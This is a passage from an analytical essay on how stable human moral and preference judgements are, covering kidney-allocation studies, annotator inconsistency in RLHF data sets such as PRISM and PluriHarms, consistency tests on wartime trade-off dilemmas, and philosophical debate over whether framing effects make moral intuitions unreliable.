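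For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), some of the same researchers interviewed twenty people, who explained their reasons for allocating a kidney to one patient over another. The interviewees gave different weights to the same features and used shortcuts to simplify difficult choices. Some changed their opinions, and some lacked confidence in their answers, for instance because they felt they knew too little about the patients. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, but they show that an unstable answer can come from a person who is thinking about the problem and knows that she is unsure.

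People's reports about their own reasoning are not fully reliable either. In the larger study, participants who completed all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them. These ratings differed most from the fitted models among people with the most stable answers, who said that more features mattered to them than their choices suggested.

### How well models predict unstable people

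Keswani and colleagues then tested whether instability makes people harder to predict. They trained two kinds of neural network on each person's choices, one based on the Bradley-Terry model, and held back a fifth of the choices for testing. They also trained a single model on half of everyone's choices, using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

The Bradley-Terry network's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and models were both unstable than for people whose answers and models were both stable. The other individual network gave similar results. The difference was only 5 points with the pooled model, but that model made more errors than the individual models in every group, so the smaller difference does not show that pooling helps with unstable people. The pooled model could not use each person's own weights, and presumably lost the most accuracy where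 those weights were steady.

Some of these errors are unavoidable. If a person departs from her usual answer to a pair 20% of the time for no discernible reason, even a perfect model of her will be wrong that often. The comparison is also partly circular. The researchers put people in the unstable group because models of their choices in one session disagreed with models of their choices in another, so we should expect part of their data to predict the rest poorly. A model with a higher error rate may therefore have learned the right values and be failing to predict noise.

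Random departures should be equally common in every session, so errors that become more common with time are more informative. The researchers trained a model on each person's choices from a single session and tested it on all later sessions. In the least stable group, the error rate of models trained on the first, third or fourth session rose significantly with the number of questions since training. The rise was not quite significant for models trained on the second session (p = 0.06).

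But the rise was small. In a regression on the Bradley-Terry network's results, a model trained on the first session began with an error rate of about 24% in the least stable group and 14% in the most stable. Each doubling of the number of questions since training added about 0.8 percentage points in the least stable group and 0.4 in the most stable. For models trained on the fourth session, it added about 1.6 points in the least stable group. So people seem to move away from their earlier choices over a week or so, but most of the errors are there from the start. Similarly, people changed about as many answers on the moral questionnaires after a few days as after a year.

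All the participants in these studies were members of the public making hypothetical decisions. Transplant doctors, who make such decisions with real consequences, might be more consistent.

### Scores for AI responses

Kidney choices are a convenient test, but most RLHF data concern language models' responses. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgements in two public data sets. In PRISM, people talk with language models and score the responses. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators score how harmful requests to an AI system are, from 0 to 100.

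Neither data set was designed to test whether annotators repeat their answers, so the researchers looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. To measure similarity, they used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar lists for prompts with similar meanings. Identical prompts have a similarity of 1. The researchers required at least 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody scored the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more.

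By this standard, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. Both percentages should be read with considerable caution. In a check in the paper's appendix that used the same similarity threshold, there were 43,933 PRISM pairs, and 55% of them were inconsistent. The paper does not reconcile the two counts.

The researchers matched the prompts but not the responses. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In the other 70 or so, the person scored two different responses to the same question and may have thought one was better, which is what a preference data set is meant to capture.

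The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It is based on only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers themselves judged that four of these pairs differ in ways that should affect the score. In one pair, the first prompt is about how a school records its pupils' grades and the second is about what personal details it keeps on them. The second scored 23 points higher on average, which seems reasonable. After accounting for such differences, Ghafouri and colleagues classed 12% of the pairs of scores as strongly inconsistent, a third of the headline rate.

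The measured rate of inconsistency also depends on the 15-point threshold. As an alternative, the researchers counted a difference as inconsistent only if it was at least twice the standard deviation of that annotator's own score differences. In a larger set of loosely similar prompts, this lowered the rate from 54% to 21% in PRISM and from 37% to 15% in PluriHarms. Some inconsistency remained, but no single percentage describes its extent.

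### Which answers express a preference?

The cleanest evidence comes from 44 pairs in PRISM where the same person scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. The researchers selected these pairs because the scores were inconsistent, so the pairs can suggest why people's scores change but cannot show how often they do.

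Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 pairs into four categories. A non-attitude means the person has no view, and a constructed preference is a view they form while answering. A measurement artefact is a score that reflects a failure of the task, such as when the person is confused about the scale or doesn't read the response. In the last category, the person has a real view that has not yet settled.

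| Category | Pairs | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the user's question | 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

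The person may have found the neutral reply about Kanye West balanced one time and evasive the other. It is much harder to think of a view about greetings that would lead someone to score the same greeting 10 and then 100.

This is a sensible way to sort the examples, but it does not test the theory behind the categories. The researchers read each exchange and asked whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. If not, and if the quality of the response was clear, they called the scores a non-attitude. All 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, fell into that category. The researchers see this as support for their categories, although it follows largely from how they assigned them. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could produce the same scores.

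The sample also contains little evidence about moral judgement, because only four of the 44 pairs involved ethical or political values. The researchers classed three of these as constructed preferences and one as a real but unsettled preference. If the classification is right, non-attitudes are mainly a problem with small talk and factual questions. Constructed preferences may be the greater concern for anyone trying to learn moral values, but three cases are far too few to establish that.

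### Differently worded requests

The researchers regarded three of the seven PluriHarms pairs as the same request in different words. If they are right, these pairs are a small framing experiment in which the same person scored both wordings. In 17% of the 281 comparisons, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points.

The three pairs gave quite different results. One contained harmless questions about the education of executives at Goldman Sachs, and only 5% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart. In another, both requests were for a way to manipulate the boron levels in a nuclear reactor. One mentioned ignoring alarms and the other mentioned suppressing automatic shutdown. The request about alarms scored 15 points higher on average, and 24% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart, including one person who scored them 100 and 0.

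The last pair were two versions of a question about how to find security weaknesses in an app. Their average scores were almost the same, at 48 and 49, yet 22% of people gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart. Some rated the first version as much more harmful and others the second, so the differences cancelled out in the averages, and a between-subjects experiment would have found no effect of wording.

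However, the wording may not have caused these changes. Nobody in PluriHarms scored an identical prompt twice, so there is no baseline for how much a person's harm scores vary when the wording stays the same. The requests are also not perfectly equivalent. One version of the app question specifies that the researcher will not exploit the weaknesses, while the other asks for detailed steps, which an attentive annotator could reasonably consider more harmful.

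### Consistency and leniency

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that random errors in PluriHarms harm scores do not average out, because the less consistent annotators also gave milder scores. The correlation between an annotator's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. The more consistent half of annotators scored prompts 13 points higher on average than the other half. The researchers consider standard noise models poorly suited to this pattern.

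But the researchers measured inconsistency across different prompts, not between repeated answers to the same prompt or to close paraphrases. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in the same annotator's scores for random sets of prompts.

An annotator can look inconsistent on this measure by making careful distinctions. Suppose five prompts about privacy range from a routine question to a request for help with stalking. Someone who scores all five at about 90 for harm will look consistent, while someone who scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 will look inconsistent and have a lower average. The correlation may therefore show only that annotators who treat every prompt on a sensitive theme as very harmful give higher scores than those who separate mild cases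 from severe ones. It is not good evidence that people who change their minds are more lenient.

Using the same measure, the paper reports that filtering out the least consistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators at random and recorded whether most of them scored a prompt above 50. Compared with the verdicts of all annotators, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they used only the more consistent half, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half.

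Ghafouri and colleagues do not explain how these counts lead to 18.6%. The counts add up to 28, which is 18.6% of about 150. If that is the number of prompts, the 18.6% combines the effects of two opposite filters, and removing the less consistent annotators changed only about 11% of the verdicts. Some verdicts would also change if the researchers removed half of the annotators at random, especially where opinion is evenly divided. Without that comparison, the result shows that it matters whose judgements a developer keeps, but not that unstable judgements caused the changes. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

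### Inattention, and how to measure it

Bored or hurried annotators could produce many of these results without any deeper problem with their preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and depend on the content and wording of the prompt. Neither point rules out inattention. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study of dilemmas, about a fifth of the people who returned for a second session failed its attention check, so someone who is careful in one session may not be in the next. People may also pay less attention to a greeting than to a political argument, which would make their consistency depend on content.

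Removing unreliable annotators in advance would be difficult. The researchers found that age, education, politics, psychological traits and several other characteristics did not predict inconsistency within themes well enough to be useful. In PluriHarms, inconsistency varied more between themes than between people.

Developers can directly measure how stable a set of annotations is by showing annotators some of the same items again. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, preferably in a different session, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, a data set of 10,000 annotations costs $5,000, and repeating 5% of them adds $250. Developers could then calculate the share of labels that change when nothing else does, which neither the search for similar prompts nor Wu's experiment with swapped choices could measure. Repeats would also show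 which kinds of question produce stable answers, but not whether an annotator had changed her mind, been distracted or never had a view.

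## Evidence of consistency, and what people do when they reconsider

A person's moral judgements can fit together well even if she would have answered some of the questions differently on another day. Researchers can test the fit by changing the numbers in a dilemma and checking whether she weighs one group's lives against another's in a consistent way. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) did this with 1,745 American adults in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*.

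In their dilemma, country A is certain to win its war against country B. It can fight B's army, bomb B's civilians until B surrenders, or combine the two. The soldiers on both sides are conscripts, and the civilians opposed the war. In one scenario, six million soldiers will die if A bombs no civilians, and almost none will die if it kills three million civilians. Trolley cases allow only two answers, but most of these scenarios also allow a compromise, such as killing one million civilians to save two million soldiers. Seventy-one percent of participants chose a compromise at least once.

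Each participant judged 21 scenarios in random order. Between two and seven million soldiers were at risk, and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. When each civilian death saved more soldiers, participants thought A should save a larger share of the soldiers.

### Could one ranking produce all the answers?

Guzmán and colleagues tested whether each person's answers could come from a single ranking of the outcomes. They used a condition from economics called the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). If some of a person's choices imply that X is at least as good as Y, none of her other choices may imply that Y is better than X. The implication can run through a chain of other options, as it does in this example with two of the scenarios:

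| 6 million soldiers at risk | 7 million soldiers at risk |
|---|---|
| 3 million civilians spared, no soldiers saved | 2 million civilians spared, no soldiers saved |
| 2 million civilians spared, 2 million soldiers saved | 1 million civilians spared, 3 million soldiers saved |
| 1 million civilians spared, 4 million soldiers saved | No civilians spared, 7 million soldiers saved |
| No civilians spared, 6 million soldiers saved | |

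Suppose a woman chooses the bottom option in the first scenario and the middle option in the second. Write each outcome as (civilians spared, soldiers saved), in millions. In the first scenario she chose (0, 6) when she could have had (1, 4). In the second she chose (1, 3) when she could have had (0, 7). If saving more lives is always better, (0, 7) beats (0, 6), and (1, 4) beats (1, 3). Putting these together gives:

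(1, 3) ≥ (0, 7) > (0, 6) ≥ (1, 4) > (1, 3)

So (1, 3) would have to be better than itself, which no set of scores can produce. She gave up a million civilians to save two million more soldiers, then refused to give up a million civilians to save four million more.

Over 21 scenarios, a person can violate the axiom up to 152 times. Simulated people who answered at random had a median of 61 violations, and at most about 1% of them had none. The real participants judged all 21 scenarios twice, once in the original version and once in a version where either the civilians supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. They did far better than the simulated people, and the table gives the share who had no violations.

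| Version | All participants | Participants who compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group willing | 71% | 59% |
| Civilians supported the war | 77% | 64% |
| Soldiers volunteered | 78% | 58% |

The right-hand column is the fairer test, because someone who always spares every civilian, or always saves every soldier, passes automatically. In all, 367 participants gave the same extreme answer throughout both versions. People who compromised had many chances to contradict themselves, but they passed more often than simulated people who were consistent except for one random slip. About 39% of those simulated people had no violations.

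Another simulation drew each answer to a scenario from the real participants' answers to that scenario. On average, these simulated people responded to the numbers as the real participants did, but almost none passed the test. The average response to the numbers therefore cannot explain why individual participants' answers were consistent with one another.

Most people (78%) also changed some of their answers when the soldiers or civilians became willing participants in the war. The changes usually went in an understandable direction. Across all 21 scenarios, 69% never protected a group better when its members were willing than when they were unwilling. In a scoring formula that Guzmán and colleagues fitted to the average answers, civilians' lives had a weight of 0.61 and soldiers' lives 0.39 in the original version. The weight on civilians fell to 0.49 when they supported the war and rose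 to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. Many people would defend this kind of context sensitivity, since whether someone chose to take part seems relevant.

Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the mind has an intuitive system for weighing moral values against each other. They present this as a challenge to Joshua Greene's theory, in which an emotional prohibition on harming people competes with reasoning about the number of lives at stake. Greene replied that his theory allows for compromises. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answer that the theory cannot explain compromises that satisfy the axiom.

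A person can keep such answers consistent by consciously following a simple rule, with no record of earlier answers. This weakens their argument that conscious reasoning could not produce the consistency because a person would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons between outcomes. For example, someone who always spares half the civilians and saves half the soldiers is choosing the option with the highest product of the two numbers, so her choices satisfy the axiom, at least when the options include every point between the extremes. Participants could not always have followed this rule, because the actual scenarios rounded to whole millions and six of them offered only the two extremes. For a preference model, it doesn't matter whether a rule or an intuition produced the answers, provided that one ranking fits them.

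The whole session took about 15 minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a person would have the same ranking a week later. Someone could apply one ranking on Monday and another on Thursday and pass both times. This would fit Guzmán and colleagues' theory that the mind builds a ranking for the situation at hand and then discards it. The ranking would then be a constructed preference, though a very orderly one.

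The test also doesn't detect an influence that affects all 21 answers in the same way. The wording stayed the same apart from the groups' willingness. A participant could still have passed if a different description of the war had made her care more about civilians. High pass rates are therefore compatible with framing effects, and with the 14% of judgements that people reversed within about a week in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study.

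### Patterns that repeat across countries

Moral judgements also follow consistent patterns across countries. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues collected 70,000 responses to Switch, Push and Loop in ten languages for *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020). The three cases had the same order of acceptability in every country, according to the 2025 paper *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*. Bence Bago and colleagues published a similar study in 2022, covering 45 countries on all the inhabited continents. Gawronski and Ng report that people in all 45 favoured the sacrifice more in Switch than in Push.

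People's willingness to accept a sacrifice varied across countries much more than their ranking of the cases did. In the data from Awad and colleagues, people in Eastern countries were significantly less willing to accept a sacrifice than people in Western ones.

These results would look the same if equal numbers of people changed their answers in each direction from week to week. The studies in 42 and 45 countries are therefore good evidence of how people in general rank these cases, but weak evidence that any one person's ranking stays the same over time.

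The ranking also holds despite the best-documented order effect. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study, the order of the cases changed how bad each act seemed, but on average people rated Push worse than Switch in both orders.

Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, makes a similar claim about many kinds of philosophical questions. Early experimental philosophers reported that people's intuitions varied with culture and with irrelevant features of the situation, citing Wheatley and Haidt's experiment with hypnotic disgust as one example. Knobe reviews the much larger body of later research and concludes that people's intuitions follow surprisingly similar patterns across groups and situations. He writes that he expected the opposite result in every experiment he reviews, and that he has no idea how to explain the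 stability.

Knobe does not claim that people agree with one another or have consistent beliefs. In a large cross-cultural study, participants read about a universe in which earlier events fully determine later ones and said whether anyone there could have free will. In Knobe's analysis, 47% said yes and 53% said no. About half must be wrong, but the split could still be just as even in every culture. A single person can also steadily hold incompatible views. She may always think that a drunk driver who hits a girl deserves more blame than one who hits a tree, and always think that luck should not affect blame.

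In *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, the philosophers Edouard Machery and Stephen Stich dispute the part of Knobe's claim about demographic groups. Downes's *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences* quotes their count of 90 studies, with more than 75,000 participants, that report such differences. In *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, Knobe accepts that these studies contain statistically significant differences but finds that the core patterns recur even in them. He also objects that many of the studies compare people with different personalities or styles of thinking rather than people of different cultures, ages or genders.

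Part of this dispute is about what counts as a difference. The trolley results support both sides because people in every country rank the cases in the same order, but the share who accept each sacrifice varies by country. We can therefore be fairly confident about which of two acts people find worse, but to learn whether most people find an act acceptable, we have to ask in the country concerned, and the answer may change if another case comes first.

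### A second look at equivalent cases

Most experiments on order and wording record only people's first answers. In *Fallible but improvable*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP), Veronika Luptakova, Alex Voorhoeve and Matteo Galizzi let people answer again. After two exploratory studies, they ran an online experiment with 1,313 participants and a preregistered analysis plan. Participants used a six-point scale to judge five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent, then judged them all again.

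In the second round, one group again saw the cases one at a time. A second group saw both cases in a pair on the same screen. A third group also saw them together, but first looked at their original answers and said whether these were consistent with each other.

| | Shown separately | Shown together | Shown together, after a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with different ratings in the first round | 61% | 60% | 63% |
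| Of these, difference unchanged in the second round | 37% | 25% | 29% |
| Difference larger | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| Difference smaller or gone | 56% | 68% | 66% |
| Difference gone entirely | 38% | 52% | 51% |

Across all three groups, 62% of pairs received different ratings at first. When people reconsidered, they reduced 63% of these inconsistencies, including 46% that they removed completely, and left 30% unchanged.

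The 62% is less dramatic than it sounds, because it includes differences of a single point. The average difference was about 1 point across all pairs, and about 1.7 points among pairs with different ratings. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that people also rate identical dilemmas differently when asked again a week later. People presumably waver less within one session, but some of the differences between equivalent cases are probably this kind of wavering rather than responses to how the cases differ.

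Wavering could also exaggerate the improvement. Someone who gave a stray answer in the first round will probably give a more typical one in the second, so the inconsistency will shrink even if she has not reconsidered anything. The researchers added up the differences across each participant's five pairs to give an overall score from 0 to 25. This score largely avoids the problem because it includes the pairs that were consistent at first, some of which should become inconsistent by chance. The average score fell from 5.16 to 3.16, so people's answers did become more consistent.

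Participants' scores fell by an average of 23% when the cases appeared separately and 38% when they appeared together, a statistically significant but fairly small difference (d = 0.27). With the prompt, the average reduction was 48%, but the further gain was not significant (p = 0.069). These percentages are averages of each person's own reduction. If we instead compare the groups' average scores before and after, the reductions are 28%, 42% and 46%, and the gain from the prompt shrinks from ten percentage points to about five. The prompt also did not increase the share of inconsistencies that people resolved completely.

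Seeing the cases side by side therefore seems to help more than being asked about consistency. People who acknowledged their inconsistency were more likely to reduce it, but some did not, and others reduced inconsistencies they had not acknowledged.

One reason the prompt added little may be that people are poor judges of their own consistency. In *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, with 814 and 1,623 participants from samples representative of the UK population. In both, people were more likely to recognise inconsistency in someone else's judgements than in their own. The same gap appeared for non-moral judgements in the first experiment, so a reluctance to admit to moral failings does not fully explain it.

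The researchers tested three explanations in the second experiment. The first was that people might protect their own views through motivated reasoning. This should weaken when they have to account for their judgements to others, but making them accountable had no effect. The second was that people spend more time reviewing others' answers. They did, but this explained only a small part of the gap. The researchers also found no support for the third explanation, that people see inconsistency in others because they know less about others' reasons. The cause is still unclear, but the result suggests that other people's questions could expose inconsistencies that people miss when they reconsider alone.

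### Is a more consistent judgement a better one?

If two cases are morally equivalent, two different ratings cannot both be right, but making the ratings equal does not guarantee that either is right. Suppose the correct rating for both cases is 2, and a person first answers 2 and 5. If she then changes the 2 to a 5, her inconsistency score falls to zero, but she is now wrong about both cases.

Whether her answers improve depends on how she makes them agree. If each first answer is her settled view plus a random error, and the two errors are independent with the same variance, then moving both answers to their midpoint halves their expected squared error, because the errors partly cancel. If she instead picks one answer at random and copies it to the other case, the expected squared error stays the same. Neither method removes an influence that pushed both answers in the same direction. The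 inconsistency score cannot distinguish between these possibilities because it measures only the distance between the two ratings.

An irrelevant influence can make answers look more consistent. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments, people were more likely to rate the two trolley cases alike when Push came first. A utilitarian who regards the cases as equivalent would have to count the Push-first group as more consistent, although the difference came only from the order of the cases. By the same standard, the instructions to reflect in the 2015 study made people less consistent.

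A defender of the Doctrine of the Double Effect would object that rating Switch and Push differently is not inconsistent. Any measure of consistency between cases depends on a prior judgement about which differences matter. The participants in *Fallible but improvable* who left their ratings unchanged may have failed to notice a problem, or they may have seen a relevant difference that the researchers did not.

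People can also restore consistency by giving up a principle and keeping their judgement of a case. In a 2015 study by Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel, participants strongly endorsed a utilitarian principle, then read a dilemma in which nearly everyone thinks it wrong to do what the principle requires. They then endorsed the principle less strongly, and the change lasted for several hours. This looks like reasoning from a counterexample, a common method in philosophy, but several hours is a short time for a change of moral belief. The result also doesn't show whether the principle or the judgement was at fault. In *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, Paulo (2019) complains that most advocates of reasoning from cases are not very explicit about how to resolve such conflicts.

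Sometimes the principle may need revising. *Inconsistency in moral judgements* (Luptáková, 2025) reports how 389 people in the UK would ration health care. The usual principles allow enough very minor burdens to outweigh one very large burden. Most of those who otherwise gave priority to the worst off rejected this. Their answers conflict with standard policy, but many philosophers also reject this implication.

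A wish to look consistent could produce the same results without any improvement in judgement. The essay *You're allowed to be inconsistent* gives the example of Carol, who says that a homeless person who steals $10,000 from a middle-class family should get five years in prison. When she is then asked about a banker who steals $10 million, she first thinks of about ten years, but remembers her previous answer and says life. The essay calls this "false consistency" if she is only matching her first answer and hasn't asked whether five years was too harsh.

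Participants who see two similar cases on one screen may likewise guess that the researcher expects matching answers. But the prompt made the researchers' interest in consistency much more obvious, and it did little to make answers more consistent. People also became more consistent when the cases appeared on separate screens, where matching their answers was harder. These results suggest that a wish to please the researcher was not the main cause, though they do not rule out a private wish to be consistent. Researchers could ask people to judge the cases again some weeks later, without showing them their earlier answers, to see whether their views last.

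Reconsidering also means reading about the same act again, which can make it seem less wrong. *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical* reports an experiment in which researchers texted 607 American adults headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. After 15 days, participants rated the acts they had already read about as less unethical than new ones. If repetition makes people more lenient about both cases in a pair by the same amount, a measure of consistency will not detect the change.

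## Whether these shifts make moral judgements unreliable

In *Framing Moral Intuitions* (2008), the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that framing effects give people a reason not to trust their moral judgements without further support. His target is moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified even if the person who holds them cannot infer them from anything else she believes. He calls these beliefs intuitions, and he counts order effects as a kind of framing effect. His argument has five steps:

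1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know this, the intuitions need support from other beliefs to be justified.
2. Moral intuitions are unreliable in circumstances where framing affects them.
3. Framing affects moral intuitions in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know that it does.
5. So moral intuitions in those circumstances need support from other beliefs to be justified.

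*Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2016) explains the reasoning behind the second step. Suppose a man reads that throwing the switch will kill one person, and judges it wrong. This commits him to judging it wrong under any other description of the same facts, just as hearing the case read in a Scottish accent would give him no reason to change his verdict. If he would have approved had he read instead that throwing the switch will save five people, one of the two verdicts must be mistaken.

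People who disagree about the morality of trolley cases can still accept the argument, because it doesn't depend on which verdict is mistaken. But they must agree that the wording is irrelevant. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* points out that a claim of irrelevance is itself part of a moral theory, although very different theories may share it.

The conclusion allows for justified moral beliefs, as long as people can infer them from something else. But in ethics, the premises of such an inference usually include other moral judgements. In the most common method, reflective equilibrium, philosophers adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that this method cannot produce a coherent result from incompatible judgements about the same act. The supporting judgements therefore have to be more stable than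 the ones they support.

### How much error a switch implies

Suppose a yes-or-no question has one right answer, and 20% of people answer it differently in two equivalent versions. Each of these people is right once and wrong once. Even if everyone else is right both times, average accuracy over the two versions is:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

If everyone else is wrong both times, average accuracy is 10%. In general, if a share s of people switch, average accuracy lies between s/2 and 1 − s/2.

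Instability limits how reliable moral judgements can be, but it doesn't show how reliable they are. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, warns against confusing reliability with consistency, since people can be consistently wrong. He adds that framing effects alone could never show that people are wrong more often than right, because even if everyone reversed their judgement when the framing changed, they would still be right half the time.

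Sinnott-Armstrong suggests that a belief is unjustified if it is reasonable to give it a 45% chance of being wrong. Switching alone would guarantee that much error only if 90% of people switched. The largest gap between two groups in Demaree-Cotton's survey of experiments was 40 percentage points, which guarantees an error rate of only 20%.

Disagreement between people can lower the ceiling on reliability much further. In an experiment Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron published in 1996, Nick sells Kathy a used car and lies about whether it comes from a year with a known defect. Participants judged the lie when the two were strangers, acquaintances and friends. Among those who read about strangers first, 88% rated the lie to a friend as worse than the lie to a stranger, compared with 66% of those who read about friends first.

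The 22-point gap alone means that average accuracy is at most 89%. The shares who judged lying to a friend to be worse, 88% and 66%, average 77%, so average accuracy was 77% if lying to a friend really is worse and 23% if it isn't. These figures hold however many people would have switched their answer.

When opinion on a question is evenly divided, framing can change which people get it wrong without raising the average error rate. If 54% say yes under one wording and 46% under the other, average accuracy across the two is 50% whichever answer is right. It would also be 50% if the wording had no effect and opinion were split evenly.

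According to *Moral Intuitionism Defeated?*, Sinnott-Armstrong's wider case against intuitionism also relies on disagreement, bias and irrelevant influences. Framing adds a problem for each person individually. A woman might dismiss people who disagree with her as less competent, but she can't explain the disagreement that way if she would have answered differently herself under another wording. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong make this point about people who change their answers over time.

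### Are the effects large enough?

Demaree-Cotton accepts that too much error would undermine intuitions, but objects that Sinnott-Armstrong never shows how much there is. For each of 30 statistically significant effects from published experiments, she subtracted the gap between groups from 100%. The average was 80%, which she treats as the chance that a person would have given the same answer under the other frame. She thinks this is probably good enough for a belief to be justified until someone finds a reason against it, though she admits her intuitions about the threshold for justification are not very strong.

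The 80% figure is a doubtful measure of stability, and it does not measure accuracy. Differences between groups show only the minimum share of people who would switch, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that these differences cannot settle the dispute. On the other hand, Demaree-Cotton left out effects that were not significant, and publication bias has probably inflated some of the others. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower.

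Her objection to generalising from these experiments to all moral intuitions is stronger. Most of the experiments use unusual cases that are hard to judge. Outside ethics, framing effects tend to be weaker or absent when people have strong attitudes, for instance about abortion, or are personally involved. The intuitionist Russ Shafer-Landau insists that no change of wording would alter his belief that it is wrong to torture and humiliate a child. Hermann (2017) likewise objects to Sinnott-Armstrong's argument that every moral belief needs to be confirmed because moral beliefs in general have a high error rate. People often misjudge objects that are very far away, but this gives them no reason to doubt that there is a table in front of them.

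Judgements about extreme cases like Shafer-Landau's are probably stable. It is less clear that ordinary moral judgements are, because people changed their answers to general moral questionnaires about as often as their answers to sacrificial dilemmas.

Demaree-Cotton also suggests that framing would be less worrying if it only made people stricter about acts they would otherwise permit, since it would then never lead them to approve of something wrong. Her survey gave this idea some support, because order affected Switch and not Push. But in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's larger 2015 study, people also became more lenient about pushing the man after judging Switch.

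Several irrelevant influences may also be present at once. If three independent influences each had a 20% chance of determining a person's answer, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Demaree-Cotton replies that nobody has studied how framing effects combine. McDonald and colleagues, writing several years later, still consider the question open.

How much error is acceptable also depends on the stakes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compare moral judgement to machines, noting that an aeroplane has to be more reliable than a skateboard. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and several COVID-19 patients who need it. If an ethicist's judgement about who should get it might well change in a few days, she should check it before anyone acts on it, even if such judgements are right 90% of the time. An intuitionist can agree, because a belief can be justified and still be too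 uncertain to act on when a life is at risk.

Sinnott-Armstrong also argues that if intuitionists defend their intuitions by citing evidence that framing effects are small, they seem to be providing exactly the support from other beliefs that he says intuitions need. Demaree-Cotton answers that the evidence only removes a reason for doubt. Similarly, someone who sees a tree and checks that her glasses are clean does not infer from the clean glasses that the tree is there. This seems right, but it means that people who know about the experiments can rely on their intuitions only if they have some answer to the doubts the experiments raise.

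### Strength and confidence

Andow is willing to grant that people's yes-or-no answers are stable enough. But he objects that framing also changes how strongly people hold a view, and that this affects the moral theories they end up with. He imagines John and Jane, who both think that it is wrong to claim benefits without a legal entitlement and that the state should support people with certain disabilities. John feels strongly about the first and Jane about the second, so they are likely to design very different benefits systems.

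Even a brief influence could have lasting results. Andow describes a student whose class on climate change always follows one on reproductive ethics. If this order weakens her intuitions about what we owe to future generations, she may dismiss arguments that would otherwise have impressed her, and later choose a different research topic.

The experiments he cites are not good evidence that only the strength of moral judgements shifts. In the five-case trolley study by Wiegmann and colleagues, order also changed the majority verdict on Switch. Ratings of the Loop case averaged 3.82 after Switch and 3.10 after Push, on opposite sides of the six-point scale's midpoint, so verdicts probably changed there too. His remaining example is a question about how much control the agent has, which is not a moral judgement.

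Ratings of Push in the 2015 study fit his claim better, since they shifted slightly but on average stayed on the "bad" side of the scale in both orders. The strength of a judgement also varies for other reasons. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong repeated their dilemmas after a week, about half of the ratings that changed stayed on the same side of the midpoint.

Andow suggests that philosophers could avoid the problem by counting only which answer an intuition supports and ignoring its strength. He doubts that they could fully do so, because they often weigh intuitions without noticing. Ignoring strength would also discard much of what people on opposite sides of a dilemma disagree about, because they often accept the same considerations but disagree about how much each one counts.

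Wright (2010), in *On intuitional stability*, offers a more hopeful reply to the sceptics. In two studies, people's judgements about concrete cases were often stable, and people had some awareness of which judgements were stable. If people can tell, they could rely on those judgements and be more careful with the rest.

Andow points out a limit to this evidence. Confidence predicted which cases get stable yes-or-no answers, but it could do so even if framing moved every judgement by the same amount. On a scale from −3 to +3, a downward shift of one point turns a weak approval of 0.5 into a weak disapproval of −0.5. The same shift lowers a strong approval of 2.5 to 1.5, which is still approval.

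Confidence would still be useful to someone who needs only the verdict. But the 2015 study of philosophers gives some reason for caution, because those who said they already had a stable opinion about trolley problems were no less affected by order than the others. They were describing their opinions on a whole topic, though, and people may be better at judging how sure they are of a single answer. Confidence is a guide to whether a judgement will last, not whether it is right, since many people were once entirely confident that slavery was permissible.

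### Is the changed factor really irrelevant?

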